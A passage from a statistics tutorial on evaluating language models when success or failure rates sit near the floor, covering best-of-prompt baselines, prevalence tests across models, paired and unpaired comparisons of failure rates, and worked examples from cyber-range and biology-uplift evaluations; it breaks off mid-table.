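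The p-value for the best of $t$ prompts is $1-F(k-1)^t$, where $k$ is the best prompt's number of right answers and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of that number for one prompt under chance. On 100 two-option questions, the best of 20 prompts needs 65 right answers to be significant at the 5% level, while a single prompt needs 59. On four-option questions, the thresholds are 39 and 33.

Yauney and Mimno tried 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks, using six small language models that they had compressed to make the tasks harder. Each prompt contained one, two or four worked examples, which made 288 experiments. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of them, but beat the maximum random baseline in only 199. So 22% of the apparent successes scored no higher than the best of 200 random guessers would on average.

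These models were deliberately weak. When Yauney and Mimno reanalyzed other researchers' published results, the share was 3% to 10%. The problem is worst for small tests on which models score close to chance, as they often do on new, difficult benchmarks.

The baseline assumes that the guessers are independent, but a model's answers to the same question under different prompts may well be related, even if it is only guessing. If so, 20 prompts give the model fewer than 20 separate chances to be lucky, and the baseline is somewhat too strict.

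Beating the maximum random baseline also doesn't make the winning score an accurate estimate, since luck probably contributed to it. The tester should run the chosen prompt on new questions, where the ordinary chance level applies again. Yauney and Mimno suggest using the maximum random baseline to decide whether this second test is worthwhile. When they set aside a quarter of each task's questions, prompts that had beaten the maximum random baseline were more likely to do better than chance on those questions than prompts that had beaten only the ordinary baseline.

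Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing, Yauney and Mimno found three that explicitly reported results from the best of several prompts. Only one of the three gave the number of times the questions were used.

Red-teamers who try many attacks and report the most successful one have a similar problem, because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose they try 20 attacks, each with 200 goals, on a perfectly safe model, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies. If its mistakes are independent, the highest measured ASR will be about 2.5% on average.

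## Estimate what share of models has the effect

Suppose eight models each answer 200 four-option questions, and seven of them do significantly better than guessing. To claim that most models of this kind can do the task, their developer needs to test prevalence, the proportion of the population of models that has the effect. The average can't support this claim because a few strong models can raise it.

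Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis that the prevalence is at most some threshold $g$. With $g=0$, this is the global null hypothesis. With $g=0.5$, rejecting it supports the claim that most models have the effect.

### Use the lowest score

Their test extends the minimum-statistic test to thresholds above zero. They adapted it from a method that Friston and colleagues introduced for brain scans in 1999. The test uses only the lowest score in the group, $m$. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that a model without the effect scores at least $m$.

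If a proportion $g$ of a population of models has the effect, a model drawn at random lacks it with probability $1-g$. A model without the effect scores at least $m$ with probability $p(m)$. For a model with the effect, this probability depends on the unknown size of the effect, but it can't be more than 1. A random model therefore scores at least $m$ with a probability of at most $(1-g)\,p(m)+g$.

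All $N$ scores must reach $m$, so for independently drawn models the p-value is

$$p=\left[(1-g)\,p(m)+g\right]^N.$$

The hypothesis also allows prevalences below $g$, but those make high scores less likely, so this is the largest p-value consistent with it.

Suppose the lowest of eight scores is 65 out of 200. A guesser scores at least 65 about 1% of the time, so $p(m)$ is 0.01. With $g=0.5$, the p-value is $0.505^8$, or 0.004, and the tester can conclude that most models in the population beat guessing.

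The tester can also look for the largest threshold that the data rule out at the 5% level. Setting $p$ to 0.05 and solving for $g$ gives

$$g=\frac{0.05^{1/N}-p(m)}{1-p(m)}.$$

Here the lower confidence limit on the share of models with the effect is 68%. This is not an estimate of the true share, which could easily be 100%. The limit is often too low because its derivation assumes that every model with the effect is certain to reach $m$.

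If the models took tests of different lengths, the tester can replace $p(m)$ with the largest of their individual p-values.

### Four models are never enough

Even if every model scores so high that $p(m)$ is practically zero, the lower limit can't exceed $0.05^{1/N}$, which is 47% for four models and 55% for five. So a test of four models can't show, at the 5% level, that most models have the effect.

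If exactly half of all models have the effect, four models chosen at random will all have it $0.5^4$, or 6.25%, of the time, and five will all have it 3.1% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the quality of the tests.

Stronger claims require testing many more models. To show that over 90% of models have an effect, a tester needs at least 29 models, all with the effect. To show that over 99% do, the tester needs 299, just as it takes 299 requests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%. No sample can show that *every* model in a wider population has the effect.

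The test also has a practical weakness, which is that one weak model can outweigh the evidence from several good ones. Suppose a ninth model is added to the eight in the example and gets 50 out of 200, the average score from guessing. The lowest score is now 50, $p(m)$ is 0.53, and the p-value for "at most half" rises from 0.004 to 0.09.

### Count the significant models

A test that counts models is less fragile. The tester tests each model separately at a level $\alpha$, usually 0.05, and counts how many are significant. If the prevalence is $g$, a random model is significant with a probability of at most

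$$\theta=g+(1-g)\,\alpha.$$

The first term again assumes the test detects every model with the effect, and the second accounts for false positives among the rest. The p-value is the probability that a binomial distribution with $N$ trials and probability $\theta$ produces at least the observed count.

With $g=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $\theta$ is 0.525. For the developer with seven significant models out of eight,

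$$p=8\times0.525^7\times0.475+0.525^8=0.048.$$

Significant results in seven of eight models are just enough to support "most models", because the lower limit on the prevalence is 50.5%. With six of eight, the p-value would have been 0.18. In the example of nine models, where eight are significant and one is guessing, the p-value is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for the test that uses the lowest score.

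The table shows what different numbers of models can establish at the 5% level.

| Models tested | Highest possible lower limit on prevalence | Significant models needed to support "most" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | Impossible |
| 5 | 55% | 5 |
| 8 | 69% | 7 |
| 10 | 74% | 9 |
| 12 | 78% | 10 |
| 20 | 86% | 15 |
| 40 | 93% | 27 |

The middle column assumes that $p(m)$ is zero. The last column uses the counting test with $\alpha=0.05$.

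The value of $g$ matters more than the name of the test. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2025) analyzed simulated brain responses for eight people and reported a "population prevalence test" with p < 0.01 when at least three of the eight showed a significant effect. That p-value is correct for $g=0$, because three or more false positives out of eight would occur 0.6% of the time. For $g=0.5$, three out of eight gives a p-value of 0.89. The result is therefore good evidence that some people have the effect, but no evidence that most do.

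*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) applied this kind of test to eight neural networks that had learned from unlabelled images. It tested each network separately, then tested whether the share of significant networks was higher than chance would produce. In all eight, the units that responded most to faces also preferred curved textures to angular ones. If the individual tests used the 5% level, this result would also support the stronger claim that more than half of the population has the effect (p = 0.006 for $g=0.5$). But the eight networks had the same basic design and training images, so the population is at most networks of that design trained on those images.

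### A Bayesian estimate

The tests so far give a p-value or a lower limit. Ince and colleagues estimate the prevalence itself from the same count. If $k$ of $N$ models are significant, their estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{k/N-\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which removes the false positives that chance would be expected to produce. With seven out of eight, it is (0.875 − 0.05)/0.95, or 87%.

To express the uncertainty, they start with a prior under which every prevalence from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After the test, $\theta$ follows a $\text{Beta}(k+1,\ N-k+1)$ distribution, cut off below $\alpha$ because false positives alone would make a share $\alpha$ of the models significant. Converting $\theta$ back to prevalence gives the posterior. For seven out of eight, the most plausible 96% of the posterior runs from 53% to 99%, and the probability that most models have the effect is 97%. (Ince and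 colleagues use 96% to emphasize that the choice is arbitrary.)

With samples this small, the prior noticeably affects the result. If four out of four models are significant, the posterior probability that most models have the effect is 96%, although no p-value from four models could fall below 0.0625. Using the flat prior is roughly equivalent to adding a fifth significant model. A reader who thinks the effect is probably rare should use a different prior, which will give a lower probability.

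### When the test misses affected models

A single-model test will often miss a small effect. Suppose every model in a population has a true accuracy of 30% on four-option questions, so the prevalence of above-chance accuracy is 100%. A test of 100 questions will detect above-chance accuracy in only 29% of these models, so the estimated prevalence will average about 25%. With 1,000 questions per model, the estimate will average about 96%.

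Ince and colleagues therefore define their estimate as the proportion of the population that would give a true positive result *in this test*, which is a lower limit on the proportion that has the effect. In their simulations, the estimate depended mainly on the number of trials per person and hardly at all on the number of people, although more people made it more precise. The power of a t-test of the average showed the opposite pattern.

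If a tester knew the test's sensitivity, meaning the probability $\beta$ that it detects a model with the effect, they could correct for the missed models:

$$\hat g=\frac{k/N-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}.$$

But the sensitivity $\beta$ depends on the size of the effect, which usually differs between models. Ince and colleagues therefore avoid the correction and assume that $\beta$ is 1, which can make the estimated prevalence too low but not too high.

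Low sensitivity makes a significant prevalence test unlikely, but no less trustworthy when it occurs. If eight models each had a true accuracy of 30%, seven or more would produce significant results in about one in 1,000 studies with 100 questions per model, but in 97% of studies with 1,000 questions per model. A tester who has at least five models but can't get more can still gain a lot from longer tests.

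### Estimate prevalence and size together

Counting treats a model that barely passes the significance threshold in the same way as one with a perfect score. The mass-at-chance model, which Rouder and colleagues published in 2007 for experiments on human perception, uses the scores themselves. As Allefeld and colleagues describe it, the model starts with a normal distribution of abilities, converts them into accuracies, and places everyone who would fall below chance exactly at chance. For questions with two options,

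$$x_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad a_k=\max\left(0.5,\ \Phi(x_k)\right),$$

where $x_k$ is the ability of model $k$, $a_k$ is its true accuracy, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Everyone with an ability of zero or less is guessing, so the prevalence of above-chance accuracy is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$.

If the fitted values are $\mu=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.4$, the prevalence is 69% and the other 31% of models are guessing. These values also imply that the median true accuracy is 58% and that about 45% of models are above 60%. One analysis estimates both the prevalence and the size of the effect, and a model that just misses significance still contributes evidence.

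In return, the evaluator has to assume that the accuracies above chance look like the upper part of a single bell curve. Eight models are too few to check this well. Allefeld and colleagues doubt that any standard curve would fit the true accuracies in their simulations, which had a spike at 50% and a second, lower peak at 56%. The statistical model also can't represent the below-chance accuracies that language models sometimes have.

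A bell curve suits attack success rates (ASRs) even less. An attack might fail completely against 17 models and succeed on 60% of goals against three others, which looks nothing like the tail of a bell curve. A mixture model would be a better choice because it puts one share of the population at the floor and gives the rest a separate distribution. Allefeld and colleagues note that Rosenblatt and colleagues (2014) proposed a mixture model for brain activity.

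### Failure rates above a tolerance

For failure rates, a tester should count the models whose rate exceeds the tolerance. Only the single-model test changes. With a tolerance of 1% and 200 goals, a model needs at least six failures to be significantly above the tolerance. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has a 1.6% chance of failing six or more goals, so $\alpha$ is 0.016.

In the earlier example, an attack had an ASR of 6% on 200 goals against three of 20 models and zero against the other 17. A prevalence analysis gives a more useful result than the t-test did. Three of the 20 models are above the tolerance, and the estimated prevalence is 14%, with a lower limit of 3%.

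To support the claim that most models are *below* the tolerance, the tester has to reverse the single-model test and count the models whose failure rates are significantly below 1%. With 200 goals, even a model with no failures cannot reach significance, so the study does not show that the 17 models without a failure are acceptable.

If each model is tested on 300 goals, a model with no failures counts as below the tolerance, and 15 such models out of 20 would support "most". But if all 20 models had a true failure rate of 0.1%, the study would find at least 15 such models only about 58% of the time. Testing each model on 473 goals and allowing one failure would raise that to more than 99%.

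Each model is then significantly above the tolerance, significantly below it, or undecided. If a report gives only the number of models significantly above the tolerance, readers may assume that the undecided models are safe.

### Sixty-one models looking for security flaws

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on vulnerability detection, giving each model 1,000 pairs of code functions. A model that guesses has a true net score of zero, and the 95% interval for the net score includes zero for 37 of the 61 models.

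Of the other 24 intervals, 23 lie above zero and one lies below it. The model below zero is a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. By chance, 2.5% of models with a true net score of zero would have an interval entirely below zero. If about 39 of the 61 models are guessing, we would expect about one such interval, so chance is enough to explain this result.

For the same reason, the right value of $\alpha$ for the 23 is 0.025. The estimated prevalence is

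$$\frac{23/61-0.025}{0.975}=36\%,$$

with a lower limit of about 25%. "No open model can do this" is clearly false, and the data don't support "most open models can".

They also don't show that most open models can't. A model that truly gets 12% of pairs right and 10% backwards has a net score of 2 points, but with 1,000 pairs the standard error is about 1.5 points, so its interval would include zero roughly three times out of four. Some of the 37 may well have a small ability that the test was too short to detect.

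Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested seven models through commercial interfaces, and all seven intervals lie above zero. This gives a p-value of 0.009 for the hypothesis that at most half of models have the effect. The p-value doesn't mean much without a defined population, and it is hard to say what population these seven represent, since they include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that is also among the 61.

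The binomial calculation also treats the 61 open models as independent draws. Of the 15 with a net score above 5 points, 11 are Qwen models, so these limits understate the uncertainty.

### Forty-one models and a false belief

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models take account of what a character in a story knows. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it while the first is either watching or away. For example, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "box" and "basket". If the model takes account of what John knows, the probability of "box" relative to "basket" should be higher when he was away than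 when he was watching.

One study tested 41 open models from five families on 192 versions of 12 stories. The probabilities shifted significantly in 14 models (34%), all in the right direction.

The researchers got this count using the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the individual tests stricter to keep the chance of any false positive among all 41 below 5%. In practice, a model needed a p-value below about 0.002. With $\alpha=0.002$ in the formula, the estimate stays at 34% and the lower limit is about 22%. Using $\alpha=0.05$ instead would give an estimate of 31%, because the formula would subtract false positives that the correction had already prevented. The estimate and limit are approximate because each model's result depends partly on the others' p-values under this correction, so the count isn't exactly binomial.

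A prevalence analysis doesn't need the correction for multiple comparisons because the binomial calculation already allows for false positives. The tester can test every model at the ordinary 5% level and miss fewer real effects.

Trott and colleagues also analyzed all 41 models together and found a clear average effect in the right direction (p < 0.001). The effect can be positive or negative, so the test of the average has its usual meaning. The average shift in log odds was 1.5, with a standard error of 0.37. This implies that the models' true shifts have a standard deviation of at most about 2.4. If those shifts are normally distributed, roughly three-quarters of models or more shift in the right direction. This is consistent with the 34%, which counts only models whose shift was large enough to pass a strict test on 12 stories.

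In a supplementary analysis of seven larger models, all seven showed a significant effect after correction, with test statistics above 6. A statistic of 6 corresponds to a p-value of 0.014, which can be enough in a group of seven but was far from enough in the group of 41. Because the thresholds differ, the same evidence from the same model could count as an effect in one analysis but not in the other.

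If all seven models showed the effect, that would support the claim that "most large open models" have it, with a p-value of 0.011. But the seven include both the base and the instruction-trained versions of three models. Counting each pair once leaves four models, which is too few to support "most" even if all four showed the effect.

The prevalence also depends on which models the sample includes. In the main group, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a sample with fewer small models would probably have had a higher prevalence. The study left out the leading closed models, and Trott and colleagues sensibly limit their claims to the models they tested.

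### Objections to prevalence

Prevalence ignores the size of the effect. Suppose one attack succeeds on 4% of goals against 15 of 20 models, and another succeeds on 60% of goals against the same 15. Both have the same prevalence above a tolerance of 1%, but the second is more dangerous.

Ince and colleagues estimate the prevalence at many thresholds and plot the results as a curve. For the two attacks, the curves would be close together at 1% and far apart at 10%. Each threshold needs its own single-model test. On 200 goals, a model needs at least six failures to be significantly above 1%, and at least 28 to be significantly above 10%.

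Averages can also hide differences between groups. In one simulation by Ince and colleagues, every member of one group had a moderate effect, while in the other group a quarter had a large effect and the rest had almost none. The group averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.78), but the estimated prevalence differed by 61 percentage points. Ince and colleagues suggest reporting both the average and the prevalence where possible.

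A more serious objection is that the estimated prevalence depends on the tester's choices. A longer test raises the estimate because it detects smaller effects, while a stricter significance level or a higher tolerance lowers it. A developer who wants to report that few models fail could run a short test. A figure such as "14% of models" should therefore come with the tolerance, the number of items per model, the significance level and the smallest true rate that the test would usually detect. In the example with 200 goals and a 1% tolerance, a model with a true ASR of 3% would produce a significant result only about 55% of the time, and one with a true ASR of 6% about 98% of the time.

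A tester could also choose the threshold $g$ after seeing the results. With 15 significant models out of 20, "more than half" is significant at the 5% level, but "more than 60%" is not. Reporting the lower limit avoids this problem because it shows every threshold that the data rule out.

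## Compare two models when one is close to the floor

When a developer claims that a new model fails less often than the old one, the baseline is the old model's failure rate, which also comes from a finite test. If the old model rarely failed, there may be too few failures for any test to detect an improvement.

### The same items for both models

Suppose a tester gives both models the same 200 harmful requests, once each. The old model fails on 12 and the new one on 3.

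| | New model fails | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model fails | 2 | 10 |
| Old model refuses | 1 | 187 |

Both models did the same thing on 189 requests, so those don't help to show which is safer. The evidence comes from the 11 discordant items. If the true failure rates are equal, each discordant item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often that many tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If only the old model failed on $b$ items, only the new one failed on $c$, and $b$ is larger, the two-sided p-value is

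$$p=2\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

For 10 against 1, this is 0.012. The test assumes that the items are independent. If six of the ten were rewordings of one request, those six would provide little more evidence than a single item.

Ignoring the pairing and comparing only the totals, 12 and 3, would give a p-value of 0.032. Pairing helps when two models tend to fail on the same items, because the luck of which items came up then affects both. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

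$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A,s_B)},$$

where the last term is the correlation between the models' scores on the same items. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Readers who have only the two totals can't make this correction, so Miller asks authors to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

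### Six discordant items

If all $d$ discordant items favor the same model, the two-sided p-value is $2/2^d$. This is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. A one-sided test requires at least five.

If the old model failed on four of 200 prompts, even a perfect successor would produce only four discordant items. The p-value would be 0.125 two-sided or 0.0625 one-sided, so no successor could show a significant improvement on those prompts at the 0.05 level.

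An old model with a true failure rate of 2% will fail on six or more of 200 prompts only about 21% of the time. The tester would need about 395 prompts for an 80% chance of at least six failures. Even then, if the old model failed exactly six times, only a successor that never fails would be certain to produce a significant result.

The mid-p version of the test counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers the minimum to five items. Arawjo recommends it for small tests. In simulations with a 5% cut-off, the exact test gave false positives 1.0% of the time and detected 28% of real differences, compared with 1.9% and 33% for mid-p. Unlike the exact test, mid-p doesn't guarantee that the false positive rate stays within the cut-off. Its highest rate in any simulated scenario was 7.7%, although some of the excess over 5% may be simulation noise.

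### Intervals for a paired difference

The usual interval for a paired difference has the same defect as the one for a single rate. If no items are discordant, its width is zero.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran their simulation on pairs of models, with the same four test sizes. For each pair, they drew two true accuracies at random from 0% to 100%. They also drew a correlation, which was usually positive because models tend to find the same questions hard. On small tests, the usual and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference far less often than they should have. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation. A simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing also did reasonably well, but was wider.

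The simulated data again came from the model that the Bayesian method assumes, though Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and some fixed accuracies. The usual paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the two accuracies were equal, but the Bayesian interval did better as the difference between them grew. The most extreme fixed accuracy was 95%, a 5% failure rate, so these results are limited evidence about models that fail on 1% or 2% of requests.

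Arawjo compared the same Bayesian method with others on a wider range of simulated results, including some very close to the floor, and preferred an interval by Bonett and Price. It adds one invented item to each of the two discordant counts. With

$$\tilde p_b=\frac{b+1}{n+2}\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde p_c=\frac{c+1}{n+2},$$

the interval is

$$\tilde p_b-\tilde p_c\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_b+\tilde p_c-(\tilde p_b-\tilde p_c)^2}{n+2}}.$$

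If the old model has four failures in 200 and the new model has none, this interval runs from a worsening of 0.4 percentage points to an improvement of 4.3. In Arawjo's simulated scenarios, its coverage never fell below 91.7%, while the Bayesian interval's coverage fell as low as 89.0%. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged 78%, and in the worst scenario its intervals contained the true difference only 1% of the time.

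### Separate items

Fisher's test is the standard exact test if the models answered different items or only the totals are available. In the example with 12 and 3 failures, it fixes the total at 15 and calculates the probability that a random division of the 400 results into two sets of 200 would put at least 12 failures in the same set. This is the p-value of 0.032 mentioned above.

When two models are tested on sets of equal size and one has no failures, the other must have at least six for Fisher's test to show a significant difference at the 0.05 level. With 200 items per set, five failures against none gives a two-sided p-value of 0.061, and six against none gives 0.030. The usual normal approximation is less strict, giving 0.04 for four failures against none, but it isn't reliable with so few failures.

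Fisher's test is often stricter than it needs to be, because it considers only results with the same total number of failures. Boschloo's test lets the total vary. It calculates the probability of getting a Fisher p-value at least as small as the observed one, using the shared failure rate that makes this probability highest. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's and is usually smaller. Four failures against none still isn't significant in a two-sided test.

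An interval for the difference is more informative than either p-value. Newcombe's method builds one from the two models' Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, with Wilson limits $l_1,u_1$ and $l_2,u_2$, the limits for the difference $\hat p_1-\hat p_2$ are

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}$$

and

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

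For 12 and 3 failures out of 200, the interval for the improvement runs from 0.7 to 8.8 points. For 4 failures and none, it runs from −0.2 to 5.0 points, which includes zero and agrees with Fisher's test.

The Miettinen-Nurminen interval extends the idea behind Wilson's interval to two models. It includes every candidate difference that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed difference. The standard error for each candidate is calculated from the most likely pair of true rates that differ by that amount. Either interval is a sensible choice near the floor.

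### How many items a comparison needs

Miller advises testers to check in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the difference they care about. The power of a test is the probability that it will. For separate items, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

items, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. Fisher's test needs roughly 10% more.

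The last column of the table shows how much pairing can help in the best case for the exact McNemar test, where the new model fails only on items that the old one also failed.

| True failure rates | Separate items, per model | Same items, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 80 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 160 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 395 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 790 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,580 |

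In each row, the new model's failure rate is half the old model's, and the old model would fail between 40 and 47 times on the separate items. The test needs about that many failures however rare they are, so halving both models' rates roughly doubles the number of items needed.

If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing barely helps, and the tester would need about 2,300 shared items to distinguish 2% from 1%. Most real comparisons will probably fall between the two columns.

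### "No worse than before"

To show that an update has not made a model less safe, developers often report that the failure rate did not increase significantly. A smaller test makes that result easier to get, even when the update did make the model less safe. If the old model fails on 1 of 50 requests and the new one on 4 of another 50, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.36, but Newcombe's 95% interval for the change runs from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise.

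To support a claim of "no worse", the tester has to reverse the null hypothesis. The tester chooses a non-inferiority margin $M$, the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the rate rose by $M$ or more. This requires the upper limit of the interval for the change to be below $M$.

Even when neither model fails on any request, the test may be too small to rule out a meaningful rise in the failure rate. If each model refuses all 300 of its requests, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to +1.3 percentage points by either Newcombe's or Miettinen and Nurminen's method. The data are therefore consistent with the new model failing on 1.2% of requests and the old one on none. With no failures from either model, the upper limit is $3.84/(n+3.84)$, where $n$ is the number of requests per model. Ruling out a rise of 1 point takes 381 requests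 per model, and ruling out a rise of 0.1 points takes about 3,840.

Giving both models the same 300 requests hardly helps. Even if the new model never fails on a request the old one refused, the exact upper confidence limit on the share of requests where the new model fails and the old one refuses is still 1.2%.

A test also needs enough power to pass a model that really is no worse. If both models have a true failure rate of 1%, you need about 1,550 requests per model for 80% power to show that the new one is less than 1 percentage point worse. With a margin of half a point, you need about 6,200.

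When the old model's failure rate is at or near zero, it is simpler to test the new model without retesting the old one. The old rate can't be negative, so the rise can't be larger than the new model's own failure rate. If a tester shows that the new rate is below 1%, the new model can't be more than 1 percentage point worse than any earlier model. As before, this takes 299 requests without a failure.

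Like a tolerance, the margin should be set in advance and reflect how much extra harm would be acceptable. For a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of half a point would allow up to 500 more harmful replies each month. The margin should also be small enough to keep the new model within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1% and the old model fails on 0.8% of requests, a margin of 1 point would allow a new model that fails on 1.8%.

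Comparing each model only with the one before it can let safety slip gradually. Five updates, each less than 1 point worse than the last, could together raise the failure rate by almost 5 points. Developers can prevent this by comparing every update with the same early model, or by setting a fixed limit on the failure rate.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI models can carry out a long cyber-attack. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

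With ten attempts per checkpoint, Fisher's two-sided p-value for 3 successes against 6 is 0.37, and Newcombe's interval for the change runs from a 12-point fall to a 60-point rise. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes for a significant result. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, 80% power would require about 40 attempts per checkpoint by the formula above, or nearly 50 with Fisher's test.

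AISI presents the result as an example of how capabilities can jump without a new model release. Some further evidence comes from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed before. If the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts there and failed every time, an exact test combining both ranges would give a two-sided p-value of 0.07, which would be suggestive but not conclusive.

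Models that never complete the attack all have a completion rate of zero, but they can still differ in how many steps they complete. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in its first ten attempts, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 also made ten attempts, comparing its 0 completions with Mythos Preview's 3 gives a p-value of 0.21.

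The step counts are somewhat stronger evidence, though the averages alone are not enough for a test. Three of the ten Mythos attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, and the standard deviation of all ten was at least 6.9 steps. If the Opus attempts varied as much, the t-value for the 6-step difference would be at most 1.9, and the two-sided p-value would be about 0.07 or more.

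The sample is ten attempts per model, because steps within an attempt are not independent: an attempt that gets stuck at step 10 also misses the 22 steps after it. Counting each step as a separate item, with 220 of 320 against 160 of 320, would wrongly give a p-value below one in 100,000. All the attempts are also at the same network, so more of them would provide little evidence about how the model would do on another one.

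### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks using the internet, either alone or with leading language models. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the core of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

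Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A one-sided test of whether the models helped gave a p-value of 0.759.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. The actual rates in both groups were much closer to the floor. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's observed rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group.

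The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models helped. Newcombe's interval for their effect runs from −10 to +7 points, and a 7-point rise would have doubled the completion rate. Someone who had set a 10-point margin in advance could conclude that the models helped by less than that, but someone who had set a 5-point margin could not.

Results further from the floor were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them (one-sided p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second comparison excludes people who dropped out after being assigned to a group, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

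Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. As with the network attack, the steps are not independent evidence, because the same people attempted all of them and had to finish the early steps to reach the later ones. In an analysis of how far each person got, the probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is some evidence that mid-2025 models helped beginners get further through the tasks, but not that the models helped them finish.

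### Harder items and graded scores

If a test produces too few failures, the tester can make it harder. A stronger attack might raise two models' failure rates from 2% and 1% to 20% and 10%, which would cut the number of items needed to detect the difference from 2,300 to 200. But a new model could resist that attack better than the old one and still be no safer when people make harmful requests in plain words.

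Allowing more attempts per goal also raises the rates, but it may barely reduce the number of replies needed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, five attempts raise rates of 2% and 1% to about 9.6% and 4.9%. The tester then needs about 470 goals instead of 2,300, but five attempts at each goal produce about the same number of replies. Allowing more attempts can also change which model looks safer, as the earlier examples showed.

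Testing on prompts that the old model has already failed can make a new model look better when it isn't. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 40 prompts. A tester runs each prompt once, keeps the 20 or so that produced a failure, and gives those to a new model that behaves identically. The new model will fail on about ten. If the tester reuses the old model's original results, about ten prompts will be discordant, all in the new model's favour, giving a p-value of about 0.002 for an improvement that doesn't exist. Running both models afresh on the selected prompts fixes this.

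A graded score, such as the number of steps completed or a rating of how harmful a reply is, can distinguish between models that never fully succeed, but it doesn't measure how often a model fully succeeds. A model could get further on average by doing better at the early steps and still be unable to complete the last one. In the biology trial, people with language models were ahead on nearly every step, but slightly fewer of them completed the three core tasks.

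Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. This is plausible but needs separate evidence, for example from a longer trial. A tester who plans to use both a graded score and a completion rate should decide before the test which one will support the main claim, since otherwise it would be easy to report whichever looked better.

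## Choose an effect measure that behaves near the floor

One safety update cuts a model's refusal failure rate from 20% to 10%, and another cuts a different model's rate from 2% to 1%. Both halve the failures, but over 100,000 harmful requests the first prevents about 10,000 harmful replies and the second about 1,000. A developer could accurately call the gains equal, based on the relative reduction, or call the first ten times as large, based on the absolute reduction.

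### Five measures of the same gains

Let $p_0$ be the old failure rate and $p_1$ the new one. The risk difference is $p_0-p_1$, the fall in percentage points. The risk ratio is $p_1/p_0$. The odds ratio does the same with odds, meaning the probability of a failure divided by the probability of no failure:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Cohen's $h$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100% before subtracting, with angles in radians:

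$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}.$$

Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual results. For a yes-or-no result with rate $p$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$d=\frac{p_0-p_1}{\sqrt{\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]/2}}.$$

| Measure | 20% to 10% | 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
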